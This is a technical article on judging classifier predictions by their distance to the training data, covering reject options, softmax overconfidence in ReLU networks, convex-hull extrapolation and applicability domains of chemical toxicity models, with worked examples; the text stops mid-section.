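# Training-data support for classifier predictions: distance to the training set and distance to training points of the predicted class

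## The two distances and the questions they answer

A classifier's prediction has training-data support when training examples with the predicted label lie close to the input. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal or molecules into toxic and harmless. It learns to do this from a training set, a collection of inputs whose correct labels people or experiments have already supplied. It then assigns a label to any new input, usually with a confidence score. That score may not fall when the input has little in common with the training set. Researchers in chemistry, statistics and machine learning have therefore used the training data as a separate check, and the simplest such check is the distance from the input to the training examples.

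A confident prediction can lack support because no training data is nearby. In *How to know when machine learning does not know*, Papernot and Frosst tested a neural network trained on handwritten digits with images of the letters A to J in computer fonts. The network could only answer with digits, so every prediction was wrong, yet it gave medium to high confidence to its predictions for a large share of the letters.

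A prediction can also lack support where training data is plentiful, if the nearby examples all have labels other than the predicted one. Papernot and Frosst's example is the adversarial input, which an attacker has altered so that the network misclassifies it. An altered image of a 3 that the network labels 8 may still be close to training images of 3s in the network's early layers. A check that measures only the distance to the nearest training image would not flag it.

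### Three distances and a line

Write the training set as pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of an input and its label, let $d$ be some measure of distance between inputs, and let $\hat y(x)$ be the label the classifier predicts for a new input $x$. The training-set distance is the distance to the nearest training point, whatever its label:

$$D(x) = \min_i \, d(x, x_i).$$

The predicted-class distance runs the same search over the training points that carry the predicted label, and the other-class distance runs it over all the rest:

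$$D_{\text{same}}(x) = \min_{i:\, y_i = \hat y(x)} d(x, x_i), \qquad D_{\text{other}}(x) = \min_{i:\, y_i \neq \hat y(x)} d(x, x_i).$$

"Same" here means the same class as the prediction. Nobody knows the true label of a new input at the time of the check, so the distance to its true class cannot be computed.

Suppose the inputs are points on a line. Class A has training points at 0 and 1, and class B has training points at 4 and 5. The classifier receives three test inputs.

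| Input | Predicted class | Training-set distance | Predicted-class distance | Other-class distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 3.5 | A | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | B | 15 | 15 | 19 |

The input at 0.8 lies next to a training point of the class the classifier predicted, so its training-set distance and predicted-class distance are both small. The input at 20 is far from every training point, so both distances are large. The input at 3.5 has a training-set distance of only 0.5, half the spacing between neighbouring training points. But its nearest training point belongs to B, while the classifier predicted A, and the nearest A point is 2.5 away. A threshold of 1 on the training-set distance would therefore flag only the input at 20, while the same threshold on the predicted-class distance would also flag the input at 3.5.

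The other-class distance does not work as a warning by itself, because the input at 20 has the largest value in the table. It is useful when compared with the predicted-class distance, and several published scores combine the two.

### How the distances are related

Every training point either carries the predicted label or does not. The nearest training point overall is therefore the nearer of the two groups' champions:

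$$D(x) = \min\big(D_{\text{same}}(x),\, D_{\text{other}}(x)\big).$$

The training-set distance therefore never exceeds the predicted-class distance. The two are equal when the nearest neighbour has the predicted label, because it is then also the nearest point of that class. When the nearest neighbour has another label, the predicted-class distance is larger, unless a point of the predicted class is equally near. In the example on the line, the differences are 0, 2 and 0.

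The two distances are always equal for a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point. For any other classifier, comparing them shows whether the prediction differs from the one-nearest-neighbour label and, if it does, how far away the nearest training point of the predicted class is. This is useful only where nearby points tend to share a label. If the one-nearest-neighbour rule is very inaccurate under the chosen distance, most of its disagreements with a good classifier will be cases where the rule is wrong.

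There is a second consequence, easy to overlook in a formula full of class labels. Let $D_c(x)$ be the distance to the nearest training point of class $c$, and take the smallest of these over all classes. The result is

$$\min_c D_c(x) = D(x),$$

which is the training-set distance again. At 3.5 the distance to A is 2.5 and the distance to B is 0.5, and the minimum is 0.5 whether the classifier said A or B. One could shuffle all the labels in the training set and the number would not move. A score that minimises over classes has thrown the prediction away, however carefully it separated the classes beforehand.

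Scores of this kind are common. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) describes one that estimates how densely each class's examples lie around the input and keeps the highest density, and another that uses the distance to the closest prototype (a representative point for a class). Neither formula includes the predicted label. Both scores still differ from the training-set distance, because the training labels determine which points go into each density or prototype.

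In practice, methods often use the distance to the k-th nearest point, for some small k, to guard against a lone outlier. With only the nearest point, adding one training point at 3.6 mislabelled as A would reduce the predicted-class distance of the input at 3.5 from 2.5 to 0.1. The inequality still holds for the k-th nearest point, since the k-th nearest point overall is never farther than the k-th nearest within one class. However, the minimum over classes may now be larger than the overall distance. For example, without the mislabelled point, the second-nearest training point to the input 2.5 is 1.5 away, while the second-nearest point of A and the second-nearest point of B are both 2.5 away.

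Averaging over neighbours is another option, but averaging over all the training points can mislead. Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, points out that the average squared distance to all the training points equals the squared distance to their mean plus a constant. The mean of the four points on the line is 2.5, which lies in the empty gap between the classes. An input at 2.5 therefore scores 4.25, while an ordinary input at 0.8 scores 7.14 and is rated as more unusual.

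### Refusing the ambiguous and refusing the distant

Pattern recognition researchers drew a related distinction decades ago, when they studied classifiers with a reject option, meaning permission to return no label at all. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a classifier that knows the true probability of each class given the input (the posterior probability). It refuses to decide when even the most probable class falls short of a threshold:

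$$\max_c P(c \mid x) < 1 - t.$$

Lowering $t$ reduces errors but increases refusals. As Dalitz explains, the best setting depends on how bad a refusal is compared with an error. If the loss from a refusal is a fraction $\beta$ of the loss from an error, the total loss is smallest at $t = \beta$. For example, if a refusal is a tenth as bad as an error, the classifier should decline every input whose best class has a probability below 90%. With two classes, the best class always has a probability of at least 50%, so the classifier should never refuse if a refusal is more than half as bad as an error.

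When the posteriors are unknown, the labels of nearby training points can be used instead. Hellman (1970), in *The Nearest Neighbor Classification Rule with a Reject Option*, examined a rule that looks at the k nearest neighbours and rejects the input unless at least a set number of them share a class. Suppose the rule uses two neighbours on the line and requires both to agree. It rejects an input at 2.5, midway between the classes, because the two neighbours come from different classes. It accepts the input at 20 because its neighbours, 5 and 4, are both B. The rule does not consider how far away the neighbours are. Dalitz attributes this to the underlying theory, which deals with unlimited training data, where the nearest neighbour is always very close.

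Chow's setting also assumes a complete list of classes, and Dalitz gives homely examples of how that fails. Some Chinese characters are so rare that a realistic training set will miss them, and a scanner will sometimes hand the classifier half of a broken letter. Adding an extra class called "unknown" does not solve the problem, because the training data hold no information on what unknown things look like. Dubuisson and Masson took up the incomplete list in *A statistical decision rule with incomplete knowledge about classes* (1993). They named Chow's kind of refusal ambiguity rejection and added distance rejection, for inputs so far from the training points that they probably belong to none of the known classes. Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012), in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, give the criterion as a threshold on the mixture density,

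$$f(x) = \sum_c f(x \mid c)\,P(c),$$

where $f(x \mid c)$ is the density of class $c$ at the input and $P(c)$ is how common the class is. Adding up over the classes removes the labels, and what remains is how densely training data of any kind lie around $x$. Distance rejection in this sense is a close relative of the training-set distance.

What the missing labels cost became plain in a practical case. Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999), in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*, wanted to detect worn-out exhaust catalysts, and had training data from only two: a fresh one, and one aged to the point where the car reaches the emission threshold. Their system refused an input as ambiguous when neither class reached a posterior of 0.7, and as distant when the estimated density fell below 0.02. Ordinary distance rejection could not tell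 a half-worn catalyst, which is still good, from one worn beyond the limit. Both are simply far from the data. The remedy was to mark out by hand an area on the near side of the bad class and another behind it, and to treat refusals differently in each. (They had not yet measured false-alarm rates, so this was a design with a worked illustration and no test of how well it performs.)

Researchers now mostly call distance rejection "novelty rejection" but otherwise keep the scheme. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021). It attributes ambiguity to overlapping classes and labelling errors, and novelty to rare inputs and to changes between the training data and the data in use. There is less agreement about the underlying cause of ambiguity. Ruggieri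 and Pugnana attribute it to randomness that no amount of data would remove, whereas Papernot and Frosst, writing about inputs whose neighbours come from several classes, attribute the uncertainty to limited data.

The input at 3.5 fits neither category. It is not distant, because a training point lies 0.5 away, and its surroundings are not ambiguous, because its two nearest neighbours are both B. But the classifier predicted A. Chow's theory does not cover this case, because a classifier that knows the true probabilities does not make that kind of mistake.

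Conformal prediction, the method that Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use, makes the gap easy to see. It tries each label on the input and keeps those under which the input is not too strange compared with the labelled examples. In a two-class problem, they treat two surviving labels as ambiguity and no surviving label as novelty. For a rough version on the line, let strangeness be the distance to the nearest training point with the label being tried, and drop any label that scores above 2. (The real method sets its cut-off by ranking the input's strangeness against that of other examples.) At 2.5 both labels survive, at 20 neither does, and at 3.5 only B does. A system that only counts the surviving labels would accept the input at 3.5, because the problem appears only when B is compared with the classifier's own answer.

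### Softmax confidence

In a modern neural network, a quantity called the softmax usually takes the place of Chow's posterior. The network's last layer computes one number per class, the logit $z_c$, and the predicted label is the class with the largest. The softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Confidence is the largest softmax probability, unless a method defines it otherwise. It depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 2 and 0 give a confidence of 88%, as do logits of −8 and −10. The softmax therefore removes any sign in the overall level of the logits that the input matched no class well.

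Le Capitaine and Frélicot make the general point that any class scores that must sum to one make it harder to tell an ambiguous input from a distant one than raw distances do. One of the distance-based scores they consider is $1/(1 + d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance to the middle of a class (with the constant in their formula set to 1). On the line, the middles of A and B are 0.5 and 4.5. An input at 2.5 scores 0.2 for each class. The input at 20 scores about 0.003 for A and 0.004 for B, so it is a poor match for both. Dividing each pair of scores by its sum gives 50–50 and 39–61, which makes both inputs look ambiguous between A and B.

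The distant input in that example at least gets low confidence. A softmax does not guarantee this, and for a common kind of network there is a proof that confidence can keep growing as an input moves away from all the training data. Confidence can also be unreliable on ordinary inputs. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) points out that raw confidence values are often badly calibrated, so that, for example, predictions made with 90% confidence are right less than 90% of the time. The usual recalibration methods can correct the values but leave their order unchanged, and the order may itself be unreliable, with wrong predictions ranked above right ones.

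### What the distance is measured between

There are many ways to measure the distance between two photographs. Comparing them pixel by pixel works poorly, because shifting a picture a few pixels to the left changes nearly every pixel, though a person would call it the same picture. Most work on neural networks therefore measures distance between features, the vectors of activations that a network computes for its inputs at some layer, usually the last one before the output. Jiang and colleagues note that their distances work with any representation, including the raw inputs. In their experiments, the later layers of a deep network generally worked better than the earlier ones, and high-dimensional feature spaces were more difficult to work with than low-dimensional ones.

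The network learned its features from the labels, so even the training-set distance in feature space depends indirectly on the labels. Distances in feature space also miss any differences between inputs that the features don't preserve. If a network maps the letter A to nearly the same vector as a handwritten 4, then the letter lies close to the training 4s, the network classifies it as a 4, and both the training-set distance and the predicted-class distance are small.

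The distances also depend on the metric. Euclidean distance depends on units, so a measurement irrelevant to the classes can determine which training point is nearest if it is recorded in millimetres instead of metres. Mahalanobis distance, the distance from a mean with each direction scaled by how much the data vary along it, does not depend on units. The relations between the three distances hold under any metric, provided all three use the same one, but they can fail when each class has its own scaling.

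To judge whether a distance is large, Tax and Duin proposed dividing the training-set distance by the distance from the nearest training point to its own nearest neighbour. This allows larger distances where training points are sparse. On the line, every training point has its nearest neighbour at distance 1, so the ratios for the three test inputs equal their training-set distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 15. The measure ignores class labels, so it still accepts the input at 3.5. Evidence that it works on real data was limited. Dalitz reports that it failed to find outliers in Tax and Duin's first experiments and later succeeded on one data set, which had very few training samples per class.

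### Two tasks and one yardstick

Researchers test these scores on two main tasks. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the score must separate ordinary test inputs from inputs drawn from a different source, often of a class absent from the training data. For a network trained on photographs of certain animals, photographs of other animals are near-OOD, and pictures of house numbers are far-OOD. Ruggieri and Pugnana treat OOD detection as a ready-made tool for novelty rejection, and cite a medical system that withholds its prediction when a patient is younger than the patients in its training data. In misclassification detection, all inputs come from the same source as the training data, and the score must rank wrong predictions above correct ones.

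The usual metric for both is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the score ranks a random positive case (an OOD input, or an error) above a random negative one. Random scores give 50% on average, and perfect separation gives 100%.

A few points on the line show how much the choice of task can matter. Suppose the classifier is right about inputs at 0.8, 2 and 4.3. For each of these, the training-set distance equals the predicted-class distance, and the values are 0.2, 1 and 0.3 respectively. Suppose it is wrong about the input at 3.5, whose true class is B. For misclassification detection, the error's training-set distance is 0.5, which is higher than that of two of the three correct inputs, so training-set distance has an AUROC of 67%. The error's predicted-class distance is 2.5, which is higher than that of all three, so predicted-class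 distance has an AUROC of 100%.

We now add an OOD input at 6.5, which the classifier labels B. Both of its distances are 1.5. The error at 3.5 is an ordinary test input, so it counts as a negative case for OOD detection. By training-set distance, the OOD input ranks above all four ordinary inputs, for an AUROC of 100%. By predicted-class distance, it ranks below the error at 3.5, and the AUROC falls to 75%. The sensitivity that helped predicted-class distance in the earlier comparison hurts it here. We can't estimate from five hand-picked inputs how often this happens with real data, but they do show that a result on one task need not carry over to the other.

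Ruggieri and Pugnana note a few recent attempts to merge ambiguity and novelty rejection under the name "unknown detection". If the misclassified input at 3.5 and the novel input at 6.5 should both be rejected, the predicted-class distance scores 100% because it ranks both above every correctly classified input. The training-set distance scores 83%.

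## How a network can be confident far from all its training data

In ReLU networks, confidence rises towards 100% as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction. The basic unit of these networks computes $\max(0, t)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved the result in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Their proof covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers as well as average and max pooling, which included almost all standard image classifiers at the time.

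### The proof, along a ray

Each unit in a ReLU network is either on (its input is positive) or off. Once we fix which units are on, every layer just multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant, so the whole network does too. Its logits are

$$z(x) = Vx + a.$$

A function of this form is affine. Other on/off patterns give other values of $V$ and $a$, but a finite number of units has only finitely many patterns. The network is therefore "piecewise affine", meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions and is affine on each.

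Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves along a straight ray away from the origin. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of a region never leaves it. A ray that has left a region therefore cannot come back to it, and since there are finitely many regions, the ray must end up in one for good. There the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of $V$. The class $k^*$ with the largest slope $\langle v_k, x\rangle$ eventually takes the lead, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Its confidence is

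$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{-\left(\alpha\langle v_{k^*} - v_l,\, x\rangle + a_{k^*} - a_l\right)}},$$

and every term in the sum shrinks to zero, so the confidence tends to 1.

Even a network with a single ReLU unit can be confident far from all its training data. In the earlier example on a line, class A has training points at 0 and 1, and class B has them at 4 and 5. A network with $h = \max(0, x - 1)$, $z_A = 1.5$ and $z_B = h$ classifies all four points correctly.

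| Input | Training-set distance | Predicted class | Lead in logits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | B | 2.5 | 92.4% |
| 10 | 5 | B | 7.5 | 99.94% |
| 20 | 15 | B | 17.5 | above 99.99999% |
| −20 | 20 | A | 1.5 | 81.8% |

The theorem does not apply to the input at −20, because the unit is off everywhere to the left of 1. Both logits are constant there and the two rows of $V$ are identical (both zero), so neither class's lead can grow. Hein and colleagues have to assume that no region has identical rows. They find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating this in every region that stretches to infinity, though they don't prove that training rules it out. Confidence at −20 is still 81.8%, the same as at the training point at 1, rather than 50%. The theorem also excludes rays on which two classes tie for the steepest slope, which a random direction has zero probability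 of hitting, and it requires inputs that can grow without limit.

Rescaling the confidence afterwards does not help. Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, divides all the logits by a constant. If we divide them by 10, the confidence drops to 85% for the input at 20 and to 56% for the training point at 5. The far input still has the higher confidence, so a rule that rejects low-confidence predictions would reject the training point first.

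Some classifiers do have low confidence far from the data. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each training point adds an amount to the class scores that shrinks with distance $d$, as $e^{-\gamma d^2}$. Far from all the training points, every score is close to zero, so the softmax is close to uniform. Hein and colleagues give an explicit condition on the training-set distance that guarantees this. On the line, if each training point contributes to its own class with weight 1 and $\gamma = 1$, their condition guarantees a confidence between 49% and 51% for any input more than 2.3 away from all four points.

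### Images, and training against noise

Pixels have a fixed range, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images. Hein and colleagues still tested its construction on images by finding the smallest factor by which they had to multiply random noise images for a network to reach 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for the network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and 28.1 for SVHN (house numbers). Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the allowed range. After the researchers projected them back into that range, each of the four networks still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of them.

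Their remedy, CEDA, fills half of each training batch with noise images and penalises the network for any confidence on them. The noise images are made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then smoothing the result. A stronger version, ACET, first searches the neighbourhood of each noise image for the variant on which the network is most confident, and penalises confidence on that variant instead.

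| Mean confidence on | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

With ten classes, confidence cannot fall below 10%. Test error hardly changed between ordinary training (8.87%) and ACET (8.44%), which penalises confidence on noise. ACET raised the AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images from 85.0% to 98.1%. It did not improve the AUROC for CIFAR-100 photographs, which are unfamiliar but look like the training data (85.6% before, 85.2% after).

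The theorem also applies to ACET networks, since they are still ReLU networks. With ACET, the multiple needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10. It rose to about $3 \times 10^{15}$ on MNIST but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

### Guarantees of low confidence

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, got a guarantee by putting distance into the formula for the confidence. Their method, CCU, fits one density $f_{\text{in}}$ to the training inputs and another, $f_{\text{out}}$, to a large collection of unrelated images. Each is a sum of 100 Gaussian bumps. If $s_c(x)$ is the ordinary softmax probability of class $c$ and there are $K$ classes, the new probability (with equal weight on the two sources) is

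$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{s_c(x)\, f_{\text{in}}(x) + \tfrac{1}{K} f_{\text{out}}(x)}{f_{\text{in}}(x) + f_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

With two classes and a softmax confidence of 99%, the final confidence is 98.5% if the density at the input is a hundred times higher under the training data than under the unrelated images, 74.5% if the two densities are equal, and 50.5% if the ratio is one to a hundred. Meinke and Hein force the bumps of $f_{\text{out}}$ to be wider than those of $f_{\text{in}}$, so $f_{\text{in}}$ falls to zero faster than $f_{\text{out}}$ far from the training data. The probability of every class therefore tends to $1/K$ as the training-set distance grows. Their theorem gives how large that distance has to be for the probabilities to be close to $1/K$.

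The density $f_{\text{in}}$ pools the training inputs of all classes, so CCU corrects unwarranted confidence only on inputs far from the whole training set. The input at 3.5 lies among B points, but the classifier predicts A. Because $f_{\text{in}}$ is high there, CCU would barely reduce the classifier's unwarranted confidence.

To test the worst case, Meinke and Hein drew a ball around each of 200 noise images, as large as possible while CCU's confidence throughout the ball provably stayed at or below 1.1 times that of a uniform prediction. They then searched each ball for an image that gave a detector higher confidence than its median on genuine images. On CIFAR-10 the search succeeded every time against an ordinary network, an ensemble of five, and a detector using Mahalanobis distance in feature space. It never succeeded against ACET or CCU. CCU's perfect score follows from the test's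 design, since Meinke and Hein used CCU's own guarantee to size the balls. The Mahalanobis detector's failure is more informative because that detector does measure distance, but in features that the network computes and an attacker can manipulate.

The guarantee made little difference on ordinary OOD tests. CCU separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 94.2%, against 87.3% for the ordinary network. Outlier exposure, which trains for uniform confidence on the same unrelated images but has no density model, reached 95.3%. The improvement on near-OOD images seems to come from training on many other images, while the density model accounts for CCU's behaviour far from the training data.

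*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) changes the output layer by adding a "none of these" class, whose logit is a positively weighted sum of squared features. The ordinary logits grow at most linearly in the features, so the extra logit overtakes them as the features grow. In the one-unit network above, an extra logit of $0.1h^2$ leaves all four training points correctly classified, but at an input of 20 it is 36.1, while B's logit is 19.

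A Bayesian treatment, which replaces the single set of weights with a distribution over weights, gives a weaker guarantee. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) describes the variance of the output in the outermost regions as a quadratic function of the input. The standard deviation therefore grows about as fast as the logit, and the two roughly offset each other. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that, with two classes, confidence far from the data approaches a limit below 1. That limit depends on the spread of the weights and need not be near 50%.

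### Networks with normalisation layers

The proof requires logits that can grow without bound, and many current networks contain layers that prevent this. For each input, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's activations and divides by their standard deviation. The resulting vector has length at most about $\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ entries, however large the original was, before a learned scale and shift. Rashid and colleagues note that the theorem therefore does not apply to networks with layer normalisation. It may still apply to networks with batch normalisation, which at test time uses a mean and standard deviation stored during training and so is just another affine step in the proof.

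Where the normalisation sits also matters. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, each block adds its output to a running sum that passes by the normalisation layers inside the blocks. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, show that those inner layers do not bound the sum, and that a final normalisation just before the output layer does bound the prediction. Standard transformers have one. (A model that reads text also has no ray to follow, since its inputs come from a fixed vocabulary.)

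In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied infinitely wide, fully connected networks without such a bypass. Without layer normalisation, there is always some training set for which the average output of the trained networks is unbounded. One normalisation layer anywhere in the network bounds the average output for every training set. This guarantee depends on how gradient descent trains the network, because outputs can still be unbounded across the set of all weights that minimise the training loss. Small real networks behaved as predicted. When the researchers trained networks on small proteins and tested them on large ones, those with the layer explained 50% of the variance in the target and those without it explained 31%, although the two performed almost equally well on small proteins.

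So the proof does not carry over to a network with a final layer normalisation. The layer does bound the lead, but this is much weaker than a guarantee of low confidence. For example, if the features have 768 entries and the output weights of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, the lead can reach $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$, which puts the confidence within about one part in a trillion of 100%. If the network before this layer is piecewise affine, the vector entering the layer grows in a fixed direction far out on a ray, and the layer keeps only the direction. The features therefore generally settle at one point, so beyond a certain distance, moving the input farther out hardly changes the confidence or any distance measured in those features. Ziomek and colleagues stress that a bounded prediction need not be correct.

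In practice, networks are often less confident far from their training data than the theorem would suggest. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs diverge from the training distribution, predictions often move towards a constant close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. The MNIST network of Hein and colleagues partly fits this pattern, with a mean confidence of 99.1% on test digits and 46.3% on noise. But the same network was fully confident on noise altered to raise its confidence, so low average confidence doesn't rule out high confidence on an unlucky or adversarial input.

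### What counts as extrapolation

So far we have used "far from the training data" loosely, but the convex hull gives it a strict meaning. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them, like a rubber band around pins. We can say that a classifier interpolates inside the hull of its training set and extrapolates outside it. On the line, the hull runs from 0 to 5.

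Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that by this definition practically every prediction on high-dimensional data is an extrapolation. They start from a theorem of Bárány and Füredi. If points are drawn evenly from a ball in $d$ dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull of the earlier points only if there are more than roughly $2^{d/2}/d$ of them. For 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion points.

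To test whether this also holds for real images, they counted how many test images fell inside the training hull, using only some of the pixels or features at a time. They took the features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs, and picked 10, 20 or 30 of the network's 512 features at random.

| Test images inside the hull | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
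|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

A point outside the hull in 30 features is also outside it in all 512, because adding features can't bring it back inside, so the last column is an upper limit for the full feature space. Yet these are ordinary test images of the kind networks classify well.

The observation had precedents. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) already noted that under the hull definition, generalising in high dimension requires extrapolation even when test and training data come from the same source. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) measured how far outside CIFAR-10 test images lie and got about 27% of the hull's diameter, which the paper treats as not too far. (That seems a generous reading of a quarter of the diameter.)

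In the main reply, *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) objected to the space in which the hull was drawn. A network's features may lie on a curved surface with few dimensions, and the hull of the training points on such a surface misses most of it. He trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs it, on the 128 last-layer features of small MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. Codes of four or eight numbers preserved the classifiers' accuracy, and nearly all test images' codes lay inside the hull of the training codes.

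Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated something like this. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of the others, and reduced them to two dimensions with eight standard techniques. The two-dimensional results no longer showed that every corner was outside, so a point may appear inside a hull after compression only because of the compression. Neither side can settle the disagreement by counting the points inside the hull, because the count depends on the space and the definition doesn't specify which space to use.

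They agree that membership in the convex hull of the training set is a poor guide to whether a prediction will be right. For example, if a thousand training points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, a new point on the circle between two of them is outside the hull but at most about 0.003 from a training point. The centre is inside the hull but at distance 1 from every training point. A hull drawn around only the predicted class would take the labels into account, but it lies within the larger hull, so in high dimension it would reject even more of the good predictions.

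Bonnasse-Gahot compared the two criteria by using hull membership and distance to the training set together to predict whether the classifier was right. Each image was represented by a code of 16 numbers, and about half the test images fell inside the hull. Distance was the stronger predictor, and the effect of hull membership was inconsistent across data sets and networks. Images far from any training point were more often misclassified even inside the hull, while images just outside it but near a training point were usually classified correctly. The evidence comes from small networks on two easy data sets. Distance, like hull membership, depends on the choice of space, but it can rank inputs that the hull test puts in the same category.

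He also tried the distance to the nearest training image of the correct class and got broadly similar results. For misclassified images, the correct class differs from the predicted class, so the finding does not directly apply to predicted-class distance.

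## Drug and toxicity models: distance to known molecules against the classifier's own class probability

Low confidence and a large distance from the training data are both reasons to reject a prediction, and researchers in drug discovery have compared the two directly. Their classifiers, called quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models, predict from a molecule's structure whether it will, for example, cause mutations or block a potassium channel in the heart. The applicability domain of a QSAR model is the region of chemical space in which its predictions count as reliable. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires any QSAR model for regulatory use to have a defined applicability domain.

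The requirement does not specify how to draw the boundary. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026) describes a software library with 11 methods for doing so. It names eight of them, including nearest-neighbour distance, a box around the training data and the convex hull. All eight describe where the training molecules lie and ignore their class labels.

### From a molecule to a distance

To compare molecules, a program first turns each one into a vector, usually a fingerprint, whose entries record which pieces of structure the molecule contains. Rybka, Danel and Podlewska (2025), in *PROFIS*, distinguish two kinds of fingerprint. Key-based fingerprints such as MACCS check for a fixed list of pieces (166 in MACCS). Circular fingerprints such as ECFP describe the surroundings of each atom, and the positions in the vector have no preset meaning. In fingerprints without a fixed list, two different pieces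 can share a position, so a molecule with an unfamiliar piece may look familiar.

The usual measure of similarity is the Tanimoto coefficient, which is the number of pieces that both molecules contain divided by the number that at least one of them contains. For vectors $a$ and $b$ of zeros and ones,

$$T(a,b) = \frac{\sum_j a_j b_j}{\sum_j a_j + \sum_j b_j - \sum_j a_j b_j},$$

and the Tanimoto distance is $1 - T$. Suppose a new molecule contains pieces 1, 2, 3 and 4. The training set has a toxic molecule with pieces 1, 2 and 3, and a harmless one with pieces 1, 2, 5 and 6. The similarities are 3/4 and 2/6, so the distances are 0.25 and 0.67. If the classifier predicts "harmless", the training-set distance is 0.25 and the predicted-class distance is 0.67. Chemists' similarity checks normally use only the 0.25.

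Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues (2017), in *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models*, mention setting a threshold by the accuracy a user needs over all accepted molecules, or by the highest error rate the user will tolerate at any one distance. A simpler method excludes a fixed share of the training molecules, starting with the most remote, and any new molecule that is more remote than the cutoff. *An Explainable 2D-QSAR Machine Learning Approach for Predicting COX-2 Inhibitory Activity* uses this method, measuring average similarity to the five nearest training molecules and placing the cutoff at the 5th percentile of the training set. About 5% of the training molecules therefore fall outside the domain, regardless of how accurate the model is there.

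A similarity threshold that suits one model may be useless for another. Jacob, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable random forest predictions of polyester biodegradability using high-throughput biodegradation data*, discount predictions for polymers with a similarity below 0.8. *Rigorous nested cross-validation and external generalization-gap analysis of a machine-learning classifier* concerns compounds toxic to brain tumour cells. Its training molecules have a median similarity of only 0.33 to their nearest neighbours in the training set, and three quarters of them are below 0.54, so a cut-off of 0.8 would put most of them outside the model's domain.

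### Novelty against confidence

Klingspohn and colleagues sorted the existing measures into two kinds. Novelty detection measures how far a molecule lies from the training set without using the labels, much like distance rejection. Confidence estimation measures how far it lies from the classifier's boundary between the classes, much like ambiguity rejection. An earlier collaborative study by Sushko and colleagues found novelty measures less powerful, but it used a single data set and left out most of the confidence measures built into classifiers.

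The new benchmark used ten public data sets of 186 to 7,747 compounds. Each was a two-class problem, such as predicting whether a compound causes mutations in bacteria (the Ames test), damages the liver or blocks the heart channel hERG. Klingspohn and colleagues trained six kinds of classifier, mostly with default settings: random forests (collections of decision trees), small ensembles of neural networks, support vector machines, boosted ensembles of very simple trees, k-nearest neighbours and linear discriminant analysis. They did not test deep networks.

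The researchers compared seven novelty measures. Six come from calculating three quantities with both Euclidean and Tanimoto distance: the distance from the new molecule to its fifth-nearest training molecule, the average distance to its five nearest, and the length of the average vector from it to those five. The average vector is long when the neighbours all lie in one direction, as they do for a molecule outside the data. The seventh measure is one minus the average cosine similarity to the five nearest training molecules, where cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors.

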